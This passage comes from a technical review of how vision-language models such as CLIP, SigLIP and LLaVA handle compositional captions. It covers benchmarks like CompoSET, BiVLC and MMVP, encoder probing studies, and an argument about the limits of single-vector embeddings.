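Most tests that change the picture, like SVO-Probes, use two separate photographs, which can differ in far more than the detail in the caption. In Winoground, a photograph of a mug in some grass may show a lawn, and one of grass in a mug may show a windowsill. A model could match both captions by linking "in some grass" with lawns, without detecting which object is inside the other. Such differences can also lower the score of a model that does detect the relation.

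*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) measured how much the pictures within a test item differ. In Winoground and four other tests, about 97% of pixels changed between the two pictures of an item. In What's Up, only 11% changed, but each picture shows just two objects and the test covers only a few prepositions.

### EqBen, BiVLC and ColorSwap

*Equivariant Similarity for Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced EqBen, a test with about 250,000 items. Three of its parts take both pictures from the same video, one uses 3D graphics software, and one uses the image generator Stable Diffusion. CLIP's group score was 36.5% on cooking videos and 3% to 4% on the other two video sets. In the 3D scenes, it passed 22.4% of items that changed an attribute, 5.8% that changed a count and 0.8% that changed a location.

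CLIP scored 79.0% on the Stable Diffusion pairs, so it can pass items that use generated pictures of the same scene. Many of these edits change what is present, such as turning a dog into a cat. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the pictures are easy because Stable Diffusion was trained on data similar to CLIP's.

*BiVLC* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2024) notes that some of EqBen's pictures are very dark or blurry. For BiVLC, the researchers generated a picture for each of SugarCrepe's foils and had people remove bad or ambiguous items, leaving 2,933 items. People had a group score of 86.8%, and CLIP had 49.1%. CLIP scored 57.3% when the foil replaced something but only 13.7%, below chance, when the foil swapped two things.

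Each BiVLC item pairs a real photograph with a generated picture, which creates another shortcut. Miranda and colleagues trained classifiers to tell generated pictures and captions from original ones, then matched pictures to captions by origin alone. This gave text scores of 67% and 75%, close to CLIP's 76%, but group scores of only 20% and 26%. A high text score on BiVLC is therefore weak evidence of compositionality, though a high group score is harder to explain by this shortcut.

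ColorSwap, which Burapacheep and colleagues introduced in 2024, exchanges the colours of objects. Its paired pictures also show different scenes.

### Building CompoSET

CompoSET has 80 generated scenes and 1,776 edited versions of them. Delisle and Perona had Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe the scenes and propose edits of 16 types. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew each scene and redrew it for each edit, with instructions to change nothing else. Some edits change one thing, such as the colour of a tin, and others swap a property, position or role between two objects or people.

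Each picture has a short, a medium and a long caption. For example, the short captions for one pair of pictures are "a red metal tin" and "a blue metal tin". The medium captions add where the tin is, and the long ones also describe other parts of the scene. The median lengths are 4, 7 and 25 tokens, and all of the captions fit within CLIP's limit of 77.

One of the two researchers reviewed every item to check that the edit matched the captions, that no other object had changed, that the number of objects was right, and that the caption made clear which object it meant. This review removed 511 of 2,287 attempts (22.4%). The discard rate was highest for edits that removed an object (41%), swapped materials (35%) or changed transparency (31%). Gemini 2.5 Flash also looked for unintended changes in 300 pairs, and the researchers confirmed two. This check would miss any change that Gemini did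 not flag, and no second person repeated the main review.

On average, 8.3% of pixels change between the two pictures. Edits to actions, poses and roles change 21% to 31%, because the generator has to redraw more of the scene. The scenes are also crowded. An object detector found an average of 20.7 objects per picture, not counting people, compared with 5.1 in Winoground.

### Scores on CompoSET and on older tests

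All 22 dual encoders that Delisle and Perona tested had group scores below the chance level of 16.7%, ranging from 4.4% to 13.9%. Their confidence intervals, which account for similarities between items from the same scene, also fall entirely below chance. The table compares five of the models. Every column gives group scores except SugarCrepe, where chance is 50%. DreamLIP was trained on 30 million images with detailed machine-written captions, and learned to match parts of each caption to the image separately.

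| | CompoSET | Winoground | What's Up | BiVLC | ColorSwap | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50% |
| CLIP | 4.4% | 7.5% | 2.2% | 47.2% | 8.7% | 78.6% |
| NegCLIP | 7.0% | 8.0% | 4.1% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 83.4% |
| SigLIP (base) | 10.2% | 10.2% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 30.7% | 81.3% |
| SigLIP-2 (largest) | 13.9% | 15.2% | 4.2% | 49.5% | 39.7% | 84.3% |
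| DreamLIP | 13.7% | 11.5% | 5.4% | 53.9% | 61.0% | 81.5% |

Delisle and Perona conclude that the recent progress of dual encoders is "likely an artifact of benchmark design". The contrast with BiVLC supports this only in part, because 88% of BiVLC's items replace or add something and only 12% swap two things. ColorSwap allows a closer comparison. DreamLIP's score falls from 61.0% on ColorSwap to 18.6% on CompoSET's colour swaps, and the largest SigLIP-2's falls from 39.7% to 3.5%. Keeping the scene fixed may explain much of this drop, but CompoSET's scenes also contain many more objects. Testing CompoSET's captions on separately generated scenes that are equally crowded could separate the two causes, but the paper does not do this.

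They also conclude that training on hard negative captions does not help on CompoSET, because NegCLIP's 7.0% is below the 7.8% of a CLIP model with smaller image patches and different training data. But NegCLIP started from the CLIP model in the table, which scored 4.4%, so its score rose slightly after further training. Without a version trained on the same captions but no hard negatives, it is unclear whether the hard negatives caused that gain.

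### Results by type of edit and caption length

The next table gives group scores by type of edit. The averages cover the 14 models that Delisle and Perona report in detail, and the last column gives the best score among them across all caption lengths.

| What changes | Edits | Average, short captions | Average, long captions | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 206 | 35.3% | 30.5% | 52.4% |
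| Action | 101 | 27.2% | 23.4% | 48.8% |
| Pattern | 101 | 16.1% | 14.4% | 29.4% |
| Kind of object | 101 | 15.3% | 14.9% | 29.7% |
| Shape | 103 | 11.5% | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Pose | 104 | 10.4% | 5.3% | 14.1% |
| Material | 161 | 10.2% | 8.3% | 16.4% |
| Count | 100 | 3.4% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| Transparency | 100 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| State, such as open or closed | 146 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Presence of an object | 104 | 0.3% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
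| Position of one object | 99 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Colours swapped | 104 | 3.1% | 4.8% | 18.6% |
| Materials swapped | 101 | 1.2% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Roles swapped | 45 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Positions swapped | 100 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

In CompoSET, the models do best when one colour changes, and all 22 scored 16 to 36 points lower when two objects exchanged colours. A model can pass the first kind of test by detecting a new colour, such as when a red tin turns blue. But if a red tin and a blue bottle exchange colours, both colours are in both pictures, so the model has to bind each colour to its object. This gap in scores is CompoSET's best evidence for a binding problem, since both kinds of edit use the same set of scenes and the same scoring rule.

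Delisle and Perona take the very low scores on colour swaps to mean that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment. But a model that ignores word order would also get zero on most swaps, as on Winoground.

Low scores on edits that remove an object may reflect trouble with negation rather than with the picture, because the new caption says there is "no" such object. Differences between edits of the same scene account for 94.7% of the variation in how often models succeed, so a test with only one edit per scene would miss most of that variation.

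Longer captions lowered most models' scores by two or three points. The largest SigLIP-2 model scored 14.6% on short captions and 12.4% on long ones. Delisle and Perona attribute the drop to the surrounding text diluting the changed phrase. DreamLIP's score hardly changed, possibly because it was trained on detailed captions.

### Generative models on CompoSET

Delisle and Perona tested six generative models on 200 of the items. They asked three commercial models to choose the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption. For the other three, which are openly available, they scored each caption by its average log-probability per token given the picture.

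| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 47.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.5% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| BLIP-2 | 5.0% | 11.0% | 2.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 30.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Some commercial models often chose a picture by its position. Gemini chose the right picture 76.5% of the time when that picture came first but 30.0% when it came second. Delisle and Perona therefore asked every question with the pictures in both orders and averaged the results.

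These scores are not directly comparable with those of the dual encoders. A model that answered an item's four questions by coin toss would get all four right 6.25% of the time, rather than 16.7%. For the openly available models, the problem is instead that a caption's probability varies between pictures for reasons unrelated to how well the caption fits them, which lowers the image score.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 42.5%, but it also wrote the scenes and captions, which may have helped it. Its score still shows that a model can detect many of these edits. All three commercial models are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so the results do not show how current models would do.

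### What a score near zero can mean

CompoSET uses Winoground's strict group score, and almost identical pictures make that score harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives these match scores:

| | Picture with the red tin | Picture with the blue tin |
|---|---|---|
| "a red metal tin" | 0.262 | 0.259 |
| "a blue metal tin" | 0.247 | 0.250 |

Each caption scores higher with its correct picture than with the other one, so the item passes the image test. But the first caption scores higher than the second with both pictures, so the item fails the text test and the group score. It would pass under the group matching score, because the correct pairings have the higher total (0.512 against 0.506).

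Changing a small detail in a picture may barely change its match scores, while one caption can still score much higher than the other. A model can then score far below the 16.7% chance level without preferring the wrong pairing, because that level assumes four scores that vary in the same way. Consistent with this explanation, all 22 dual encoders had a higher image score than text score. The pattern is reversed on Winoground, where the pictures differ more. The largest SigLIP-2 had an image score of 29.6%, above the chance level of 25%, and a text score of 24.5%.

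On What's Up, Delisle and Perona found that CLIP picked "on" correctly for 92.2% of the relevant photographs but "under" for only 22.3%, which gave a group score of 3.9%. Under Zhu and colleagues' looser rule, CLIP was well above chance on the on/under pairs, though not on left and right. Delisle and Perona report no group matching scores for CompoSET, so we don't know whether its low scores understate what models can do.

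### Visual detail and synthetic pictures

A dual encoder may also fail because the edit is too small for its image encoder to detect. CompoSET's pictures are 1,024 pixels wide, but the basic CLIP model shrinks them to 224 and divides each into 49 patches. The median edit changes 4.8% of the pixels, an area of about two or three patches. CLIP's vectors for the original and edited pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.986, compared with 0.609 for two unrelated scenes.

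A high cosine does not prove that the detail is missing, since a small difference between vectors can still be consistent. The paper lacks two controls: training a classifier to detect the edit from the picture vectors alone, and enlarging the edited region or varying the resolution for a single model. SigLIP-2 rose from 11.3% in its base version to 13.6% in a version that takes pictures 384 pixels wide, but that version also has a larger network, so the gain may not come from resolution. The paper also gives no human score, so it is unclear how many of the edits people would miss.

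Synthetic pictures alone probably do not explain the failures, since CLIP scored 79.0% on EqBen's Stable Diffusion pairs but only 3% to 4% on two sets of real video frames. But all of CompoSET's pictures come from one generator, and nobody has tested the same edits in real photographs.

### Testing one element at a time

A model can also fail because it does not recognise an element of the caption, or recognises it alone but not within a longer sentence. *Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) separates these failures by keeping the picture fixed and changing the caption. Its test, SCoDA, uses about 4,000 photographs from Visual Genome.

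The test has 24,600 full captions and 152,200 short ones. Each full caption has one short caption per element, and the same replacement is made in both to create the foils. For example, if the foil for the full caption replaces "sofa" with "chair", the short caption mentions only a sofa and its foil mentions only a chair. The items were balanced until three text-only models scored close to chance.

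Recognition is the share of short pairs in which the true caption scores higher. The integration gap is the percentage of that accuracy lost in full captions:

$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\text{accuracy in full captions}}{\text{accuracy in short captions}}$$

| | SugarCrepe | Recognition | Integration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 81.0% | 69.5% | 2.3% |
| NegCLIP | 85.0% | 72.8% | 3.0% |
| CE-CLIP | 87.0% | 72.6% | 3.7% |
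| CLIC | 84.0% | 70.8% | −0.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | 84.4% | 74.2% | 2.9% |
| BLIP | 92.9% | 80.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 91.3% | 86.1% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.7% | 89.8% | 0.2% |

People scored about 94% on both short and full captions. CLIP's main weakness here is recognition, since it got about 30% of the short pairs wrong and lost less than two more points with full captions. CE-CLIP improved the most of the fine-tuned models on SugarCrepe, but its accuracy drops more than CLIP's from short to full captions. CLIC did slightly better with full captions than with short ones.

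These gaps could be small even if binding is hard. SCoDA's foils mention an element that is not in the picture, so a model can reject them without tracking which property belongs to which object. The integration gap mainly measures whether a model misses an element when the caption contains other words, much as CompoSET's longer captions do.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested which additions make a caption harder, using four foils per caption that all changed the same kind of element. In captions with objects, attributes and relations, each extra attribute lowered accuracy on attribute foils by 4.8 points for CLIP and 5.4 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. Each extra object lowered accuracy on object foils by 3.3 points for CLIP and 1.6 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. Extra relations had a smaller effect on relation foils, and it was not statistically significant for either model. Adding a kind of element that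 the foils did not change usually had less effect.

Part of this effect appears in the text encoder, before the caption is compared with a picture. In captions with only objects and attributes, the distance between CLIP's vectors for a true caption and its attribute foils shrank by 9.9% of its starting value with each extra attribute and by 6.2% with each extra object. All eight text encoders that Gandhi and colleagues examined showed the same pattern, though for two of them the difference on attribute foils was within the margin of error.

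## Where the information is lost: probes of the encoders and proofs about embeddings

A dual encoder can confuse "a red cube and a blue sphere" with "a blue cube and a red sphere" for any of three reasons. Its picture vector may not record which object is red, its text vector may not, or both may record it in forms that the cosine cannot compare. The match score looks the same in all three cases. Diwan and colleagues' experiments with reworded captions pointed to the third explanation for CLIP but did not examine the picture vectors. CompoSET doesn't settle the question either, since Delisle and Perona measure failures without identifying their mechanism.

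Researchers look for the missing information with probes, which are small classifiers or decoders trained to read one kind of information from a frozen model's vectors. For example, a linear probe for the colour of a cube learns weights w_c and a constant b_c for each colour c, and predicts the colour with the highest value of w_c · v + b_c, where v is the frozen vector. If the probe predicts the right colour for new pictures, then v contains the colour in an easily readable form, though the model may not use it when computing a match score. Failure is weaker evidence that v lacks the colour, because a different probe or more training examples might have succeeded.

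### Rebuilding captions from their vectors

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, examined the text vector without pictures. They wrote 18,100 short captions and paired the objects at random, as in "a crab lifting a rhino", so that a decoder could not guess them. They trained the language model T5 on about three million web captions to rebuild each caption from its text vector. The table shows how often T5 reproduced the whole caption exactly. SBERT is a sentence encoder trained only on text.

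| Type of caption | CLIP, small | CLIP, large | NegCLIP | SBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 3.0% | 33.0% | 2.3% | 54.0% |
| an orange cat | 38.2% | 81.8% | 42.2% | 91.8% |
| a cat and a dog | 13.4% | 48.4% | 52.8% | 56.0% |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 17.8% | 23.6% | 35.6% | 32.8% |
| a cat chasing a dog | 6.6% | 37.2% | 39.4% | 48.8% |
| a cat to the left of a dog | 6.2% | 17.8% | 36.2% | 44.8% |
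| Average over all types | 13.2% | 28.5% | 28.6% | 41.6% |

The averages leave out captions with numbers or negation, on which the vision-language encoders did even worse. To check the method, Kamath and colleagues trained another T5 encoder specifically to encode a sentence as one vector. The decoder rebuilt 92.9% of the captions from that encoder's vectors, so the low scores are not due to a general limit on what a single vector can hold.

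However, low exact-reconstruction scores overstate how much information is missing, because one error makes the whole caption count as wrong. The small CLIP model scores 3.0% on captions like "a cat", although CLIP is best at recognising a single animal. The decoder often adds a plausible detail, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand". Longer captions also offer more chances for an error.

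To relate these failures to image-text matching, Kamath and colleagues collected 600 pairs of COCO photographs whose captions differ by one word, and scored models on them with Winoground's metrics. When the captions differed in a simple verb, such as "sitting" or "flying", the large CLIP model had a text score of 89%, and the decoder reconstructed 72% of comparable captions. When they differed in whether one object was to the left or right of another, the text score was 8% and the decoder reconstructed 4% of comparable captions.

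The same link appeared within individual items. When the decoder got at least one of an item's two captions wrong, CLIP failed the text test 83% of the time and the image test 96% of the time. When the decoder got both right, CLIP still failed the text test 47% of the time and the image test 59% of the time. Kamath and colleagues conclude that a recoverable caption is necessary for correct matching but not sufficient. These figures clearly show that it is not sufficient. Whether it is necessary is less certain, because the decoder's errors and CLIP's could have a common cause. For example, words such as "left" are rare in web captions, which would make them hard for both models to learn.

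### Colours bound to objects in both vectors

In an easier test of both encoders, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, by Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, tested whether a linear probe could read the colour of one named object from the frozen vector for a two-object scene. The scenes came from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated coloured shapes, and from two sets of rendered animals. Each combination of colour and object appeared in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising "red cube".

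On CLEVR, the probes identified the right colour out of eight for 96% of pictures and 100% of captions. But the whole model chose the true caption over one with the colours swapped 56% of the time, where chance is 50%.

The random baseline for the probes is 12%, but a fairer comparison is with vectors that record the colours without binding them. If a vector recorded only which two colours were present, a probe would assign them to the right objects about half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained new encoders to recognise which attributes a scene contains without linking them to objects. Probes on those vectors reached 66% for pictures and 85% for text, so some binding information can survive in a vector even when training doesn't require it. CLIP's lead over these encoders is still a large 30 points for pictures, but only 15 for text.

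As the number of objects in a scene grew, the probe's accuracy stayed above 80% for text but fell from about 90% to about 60% for images. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that the words in a caption already separate the objects, while the image encoder has to separate them itself. In another experiment, a linear classifier detected a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes with more than 80% accuracy for up to 35 objects, whereas matching images to suitable captions with CLIP's scores did no better than chance.

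These results are compatible with the low reconstruction rates. T5 had to produce every word of an unusual caption, while the linear probe only had to choose among eight colours for an object already known to be present. A text vector can hold enough information for the second task but not the first. The results do contradict the stronger claim that CLIP's encoders discard all binding information.

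### Repairing the comparison with one matrix

Two vectors can both contain the colours without their cosine reflecting them, because the encoders can store the same information in different positions. Suppose the image encoder records "the cube is red" in the fifth number of its vector and the text encoder records it in the ninth. A dot product multiplies the fifth number by the fifth and the ninth by the ninth, so it never multiplies the two records together. In real encoders the information is spread over many numbers, but a linear map can correct the same kind of mismatch.

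Koishigarina and colleagues therefore left both encoders frozen and trained a single matrix A, which they applied to the text vector before the comparison:

$$s(I,C)=f(I)\cdot A\,g(C)$$

Here f(I) is the picture vector and g(C) is the text vector. The matrix starts as the identity, which leaves the score unchanged. Training then adjusts it so that true captions score higher than ones with swapped properties. The table gives the share of cases in which the true caption scored higher. In the last column, the encoders were also trained this way, and the model for ARO and SugarCrepe is NegCLIP. Chance is 50% throughout.

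| | CLIP | CLIP with the matrix | Encoders trained too |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58% | 95% | 100% |
| Rendered animals, colours tied to positions | 53% | 97% | 100% |
| Rendered animals, colours in random positions | 50% | 94% | 100% |
| ARO, relation | 63% | 82% | 81% |
| ARO, attribute | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 62% | 74% | 75% |

The synthetic scenes provide better evidence than ARO and SugarCrepe because a blue cube with a red sphere is as plausible as the reverse, so the correct caption can't be identified from the wording alone. On ARO and SugarCrepe, the matrix could also have learned to give odd sentences lower scores whatever the picture, as can happen when the whole model is trained on hard negatives. Training the matrix on Conceptual Captions instead of COCO reduced the SugarCrepe result from 74% to 68%, which is consistent with part of the gain coming from familiar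 captions.

Koishigarina and colleagues also compared the weights of the colour probes for images with those for text. On CLEVR, the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was 0.20 before the linear map and 0.75 after it, so the map had brought the directions that encode colour in images and text closer together. Ordinary contrastive training does little to encourage this alignment.

On a test of spatial relations, the learned matrix did no better than CLIP unless its training included spatial examples. Its success with colours therefore does not show that CLIP's vectors encode roles such as who chases whom.

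### An argument that one vector space cannot do everything

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem is more basic than training. They ask whether an ideal dual encoder, comparing single vectors by cosine, could meet four conditions:

1. **Content.** A picture scores higher with the names of objects it contains than with other names. Pictures of the same object with different properties also stay closer together than pictures of different objects.
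2. **Attribute binding.** Pictures with the same objects and properties in different pairings have different vectors.
3. **Spatial relations.** Pictures with different arrangements have different vectors, and pictures that share an arrangement are closer than those that don't.
4. **Negation.** "Not a cat" scores low with pictures of cats, and "not a cat" and "not a dog" are more alike than "a cat" and "a dog".

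The argument begins with content. Write i(x) for the vector of a typical picture of object x. A picture containing both x and y should be close to i(x) and i(y) and far from every other object's vector. Kang and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem and assume that the vectors of all the objects add up to roughly zero. The best vector for the joint picture is then the sum of the two single ones, scaled to length one:

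$$i(x,y)=\frac{i(x)+i(y)}{\lVert i(x)+i(y)\rVert}$$

Next, they add a property. A picture of a red car should still resemble other pictures of cars, so its vector is the car's vector with a small change. They assume that the change points in the direction of the text vector for "red", written t(a). For attributes a and b that are equally typical of both objects, this gives

$$i(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,i(x)+p\,t(a),\qquad i(y_b)=(1-\delta)\,i(y)+q\,t(b)$$

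where δ is small, and p and q depend on the attribute but not on the object. Adding the two vectors gives

$$i(x_a,y_b)\;\propto\;(1-\delta)\,[\,i(x)+i(y)\,]+p\,t(a)+q\,t(b)$$

Swapping the attributes leaves this sum unchanged, so a picture of a red car and a black ball would have the same vector as one of a black car and a red ball. Any given caption would then score the same with both pictures.

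For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues use three pictures. The first shares an object's location with the second and a relation with the third. They find that the spatial part of the first picture's vector can resemble the second's only if it opposes the third's. For negation, their conditions require the vector of "not x" to be the exact opposite of the vector of "x". But reversing two vectors does not change the cosine between them, so "not a cat" and "not a dog" are exactly as similar as "a cat" and "a dog", which violates the last condition.

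According to the abstract, no such space can do any two of the four things at once. The proofs are meant to show only that content conflicts with each of the other three.

Even the narrower result depends on a step that the conditions do not require. The content condition says only that the right objects must score higher than the wrong ones. The proof replaces this with the single best vector for the purpose, which leaves no room for anything else. A counterexample for binding is easy to construct. Let s be the shared vector above, and let r be a direction at right angles to all the object and attribute vectors. Give the two pictures the vectors

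$$\frac{s+\varepsilon r}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{s-\varepsilon r}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Both vectors still rank every object and attribute name in the same order as s does, because r contributes nothing to their cosines with those names. They are distinct, however, since the cosine between them is (1 − ε²)/(1 + ε²), or about 0.92 for ε = 0.2. If each full caption gets the same vector as its picture, the right pairing scores 1 and the wrong one 0.92. Doing this for every combination of objects and properties would need many such directions, and the proof does not cover how many fit into 512 or 768 dimensions.

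The probe results also count against the argument as a description of CLIP. If the two pairings had the same vector, no probe could name the colour of the cube 96% of the time. In the experiments above, a linear map raised accuracy on CLEVR to 95% and fine-tuning the encoders raised it to 100%, although Kang and colleagues write that retraining, fine-tuning or re-projecting CLIP's vectors cannot give the space the desired properties. The fine-tuned model also ranked the true caption first among all captions for 97% of the pictures, so it represented both content and binding, at least in simple scenes.

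Sums of object and attribute vectors represent well which objects and attributes are present. It is still plausible that a model trained mainly on this content will tend to learn embeddings close to such sums, so that binding, or which attribute belongs to which object, has little effect on cosine similarity.

The argument applies to CLIP, SigLIP, NegCLIP and other dual encoders that represent each input as one vector. It does not apply to cross-encoders, or to generative models that read a separate vector for each image patch. It also does not apply to Kang and colleagues' remedy, which computes the cosine between every text token and every image patch and trains a small network to score the resulting grid. With about 20,000 training samples, this raised CLIP's accuracy from 30.5% to 63.7% on What's Up and from 41.5% to 48.6% on a test of negation. Chance is 25% on both tests. On SugarCrepe's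 swapped objects, a version for natural captions raised accuracy only from 60.2% to 63.8%.

### MMVP: different pictures with nearly the same CLIP vector

Many generative models use CLIP's image encoder to give their language model visual information. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these models also inherit CLIP's weaknesses. They searched two large image collections for pairs of images whose CLIP vectors had a cosine above 0.95 but whose vectors from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, had a cosine below 0.6. This gap suggests that CLIP compresses differences between the images that DINOv2 preserves.

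They built MMVP, a benchmark of 150 of these picture pairs and 300 questions such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" A model gets credit only if it answers the question correctly for both pictures, so random guessing scores 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat chance, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people.

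Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine kinds, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and colour, and built a matching test with 15 pairs for each kind. The original CLIP model averaged 19.3%, and the best of ten dual encoders averaged 39.3%. Larger models and more training data helped with only two kinds, colour and an object's state.

The kinds of difference that were hard for CLIP also tended to be hard for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two generative models built on its encoder, with a correlation above 0.7 for each. But with only nine kinds to compare, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9, and some kinds may be hard for any model.

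Changing the encoder gives more direct evidence. When Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2's features into LLaVA's visual input, LLaVA's MMVP score rose until DINOv2 supplied about three-quarters of the mix, but the model got worse at following instructions as DINOv2's share grew. Alternating the two sets of features instead of mixing them improved the answers without weakening instruction following. So part of LLaVA's trouble with these pictures comes from the features CLIP's encoder supplies.

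It is less clear how far this generalises. Tong and colleagues chose pairs on which CLIP was likely to fail, so MMVP cannot measure how often the encoder causes errors on ordinary pictures. They also selected the pairs using CLIP's single summary vector for each image, but a model such as LLaVA uses the patch vectors, which may differ even when the summary vectors are nearly identical.

### Visual information that the language model does not use

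In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) measured what visual information is available before the language model processes it. They connected each of four image encoders to the same language model, Vicuna, and compared the full model's answers with answers read directly from its encoder. In a matching task, one picture has a marked point and a second has four, labelled A to D. The direct readout picks the point in the second picture whose patch vector is most similar to that of the marked point in the first. For depth, they trained a small network on the encoder's features.

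The table gives the results for the CLIP encoder. In the last column, the full model received a blank picture.

| Task | Chance | Direct readout | Full model | Full model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer | 50% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Same point in another view or light | 25% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Same part of a similar object | 25% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
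| Part with the same function | 25% | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Picture in the same art style | 50% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Odd object out | 25–33% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

On five of the six tasks, the full model scored at most about two points higher with the picture than without it. A better encoder did not help much. DINOv2 had the best direct readout on five tasks, including 81.9% on matching the same point, but the full model built on it scored only 17.0% on that task.

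Fu and colleagues then looked for where the failure occurs. Direct readouts still worked in the layer that connects the encoder to the language model and in most of the language model, with some sharp drops in its last layer. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt helped only slightly. When they trained the encoder, the connecting layer or the language model separately, with the same number of adjustable parameters, training the language model gave the largest gain on most tasks. They conclude that the language model fails to use visual information available to it.

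The comparison somewhat favours the readout, which is given the positions of the marked points, whereas the full model must first find the labels A to D in the picture. Training the language model increased its attention to those labels and points, so part of the original failure may have been in locating them. Vicuna had also stayed frozen while the layer connecting it to the image encoder was trained. However, Fu and colleagues found the same kind of drop in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders were trained further as part of the full model.

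Two other studies support the distinction between available and used information. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that linear probes on the encoders of LLaVA-OneVision and Phi-3.5 solved two very simple visual tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy, although the full models did poorly on them. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information about the outlines of objects builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply. But in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual features of three CLIP-based models by blocking some of the exchange of information within them, and found that the language model could largely make up for the loss.

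MMVP and *Hidden in plain sight* locate different errors because MMVP starts from pictures that CLIP barely separates, while *Hidden in plain sight* mostly uses tasks that the encoders could already do. Neither uses captions with swapped roles.

### Estimating the share of unused information with an imperfect probe

Finding out how common each failure is requires probing the model on the questions it gets wrong. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoded but Unused* for questions about an object's colour, material or shape, such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" At each layer of the language model, they took the vectors for the part of the picture that contains the object and checked whether words such as "red" ranked above the competing answers. In the two models they tested, these vectors come before the question in the input and so can contain information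 only from the picture.

The probe found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. But a probe can report evidence that isn't there, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the model had encoded the evidence. In the remaining share, 1 − μ, the evidence is absent and a good probe should usually find nothing. Over all errors, therefore,

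$$P(\text{finds nothing})\;\ge\;(1-\mu)\,P(\text{finds nothing}\mid\text{evidence absent})$$

Rearranging gives

$$\mu\;\ge\;1-\frac{P(\text{finds nothing})}{P(\text{finds nothing}\mid\text{evidence absent})}$$

The lower probability can't be observed directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues replace it with the rate at which the probe finds nothing after they make the object harder to see, for instance by blurring it. They assume that this rate is no higher than the true probability. If so, at least 77.5% of these errors for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen would be failures to use the evidence, even if the probe is often wrong.

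Some errors seem to begin in the representations. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language* (2026) found that specific mistakes, such as seeing a red flower as blue, correlate strongly with the overlap between a model's internal vectors for the concepts involved.

Intervening in a model can test whether the information affects the answer, which a probe cannot do. Veikherman and colleagues increased the models' attention to the object in question, which corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) likewise raised the accuracy of LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without any training, by masking the image to highlight the regions that received most attention in the deeper layers. Both methods direct a model to the right region, which can be enough when a question concerns one property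 of one object, but a caption about who chases whom also requires the model to relate two regions of the image.

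## How generative models do on these tests, and why they still err

Unlike CLIP, a generative model does not output a match score, so researchers have to derive one from its answers or from the probabilities it assigns to them. On Winoground, the same model can get a group score of 10% or 30% depending on how researchers question it.

### Turning text into a match score

*Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* gives the example of a photograph of people posing in a kitchen. The true caption is "people are posing in a kitchen" and the foil is "people are cooking in a kitchen". One way to score them is by caption likelihood, the caption's probability given the picture. For a caption t of m tokens and a picture i, the average per token is

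$$s(t,i)=\left(\prod_{k=1}^{m}P(t_k\mid t_{<k},\,i)\right)^{1/m}$$

where t_k is the k-th token and t_{<k} stands for the tokens before it. The exponent 1/m stops longer captions from scoring lower just because of their length.

People in kitchens cook more often than they pose, so the model may prefer the foil even though it does not fit the picture. The paper's correction for this starts from Bayes' rule. For a given picture,

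$$P(t\mid i)\;\propto\;P(i\mid t)\,P(t)$$

The first factor on the right is how well the caption accounts for the picture, and the second is how likely the caption is without the picture. If common sentences are no more likely than rare ones to be the true caption in a test, the second factor only adds bias, and dividing by it removes that bias:

$$s_\alpha(t,i)=\frac{P(t\mid i)}{P(t)^{\alpha}}$$

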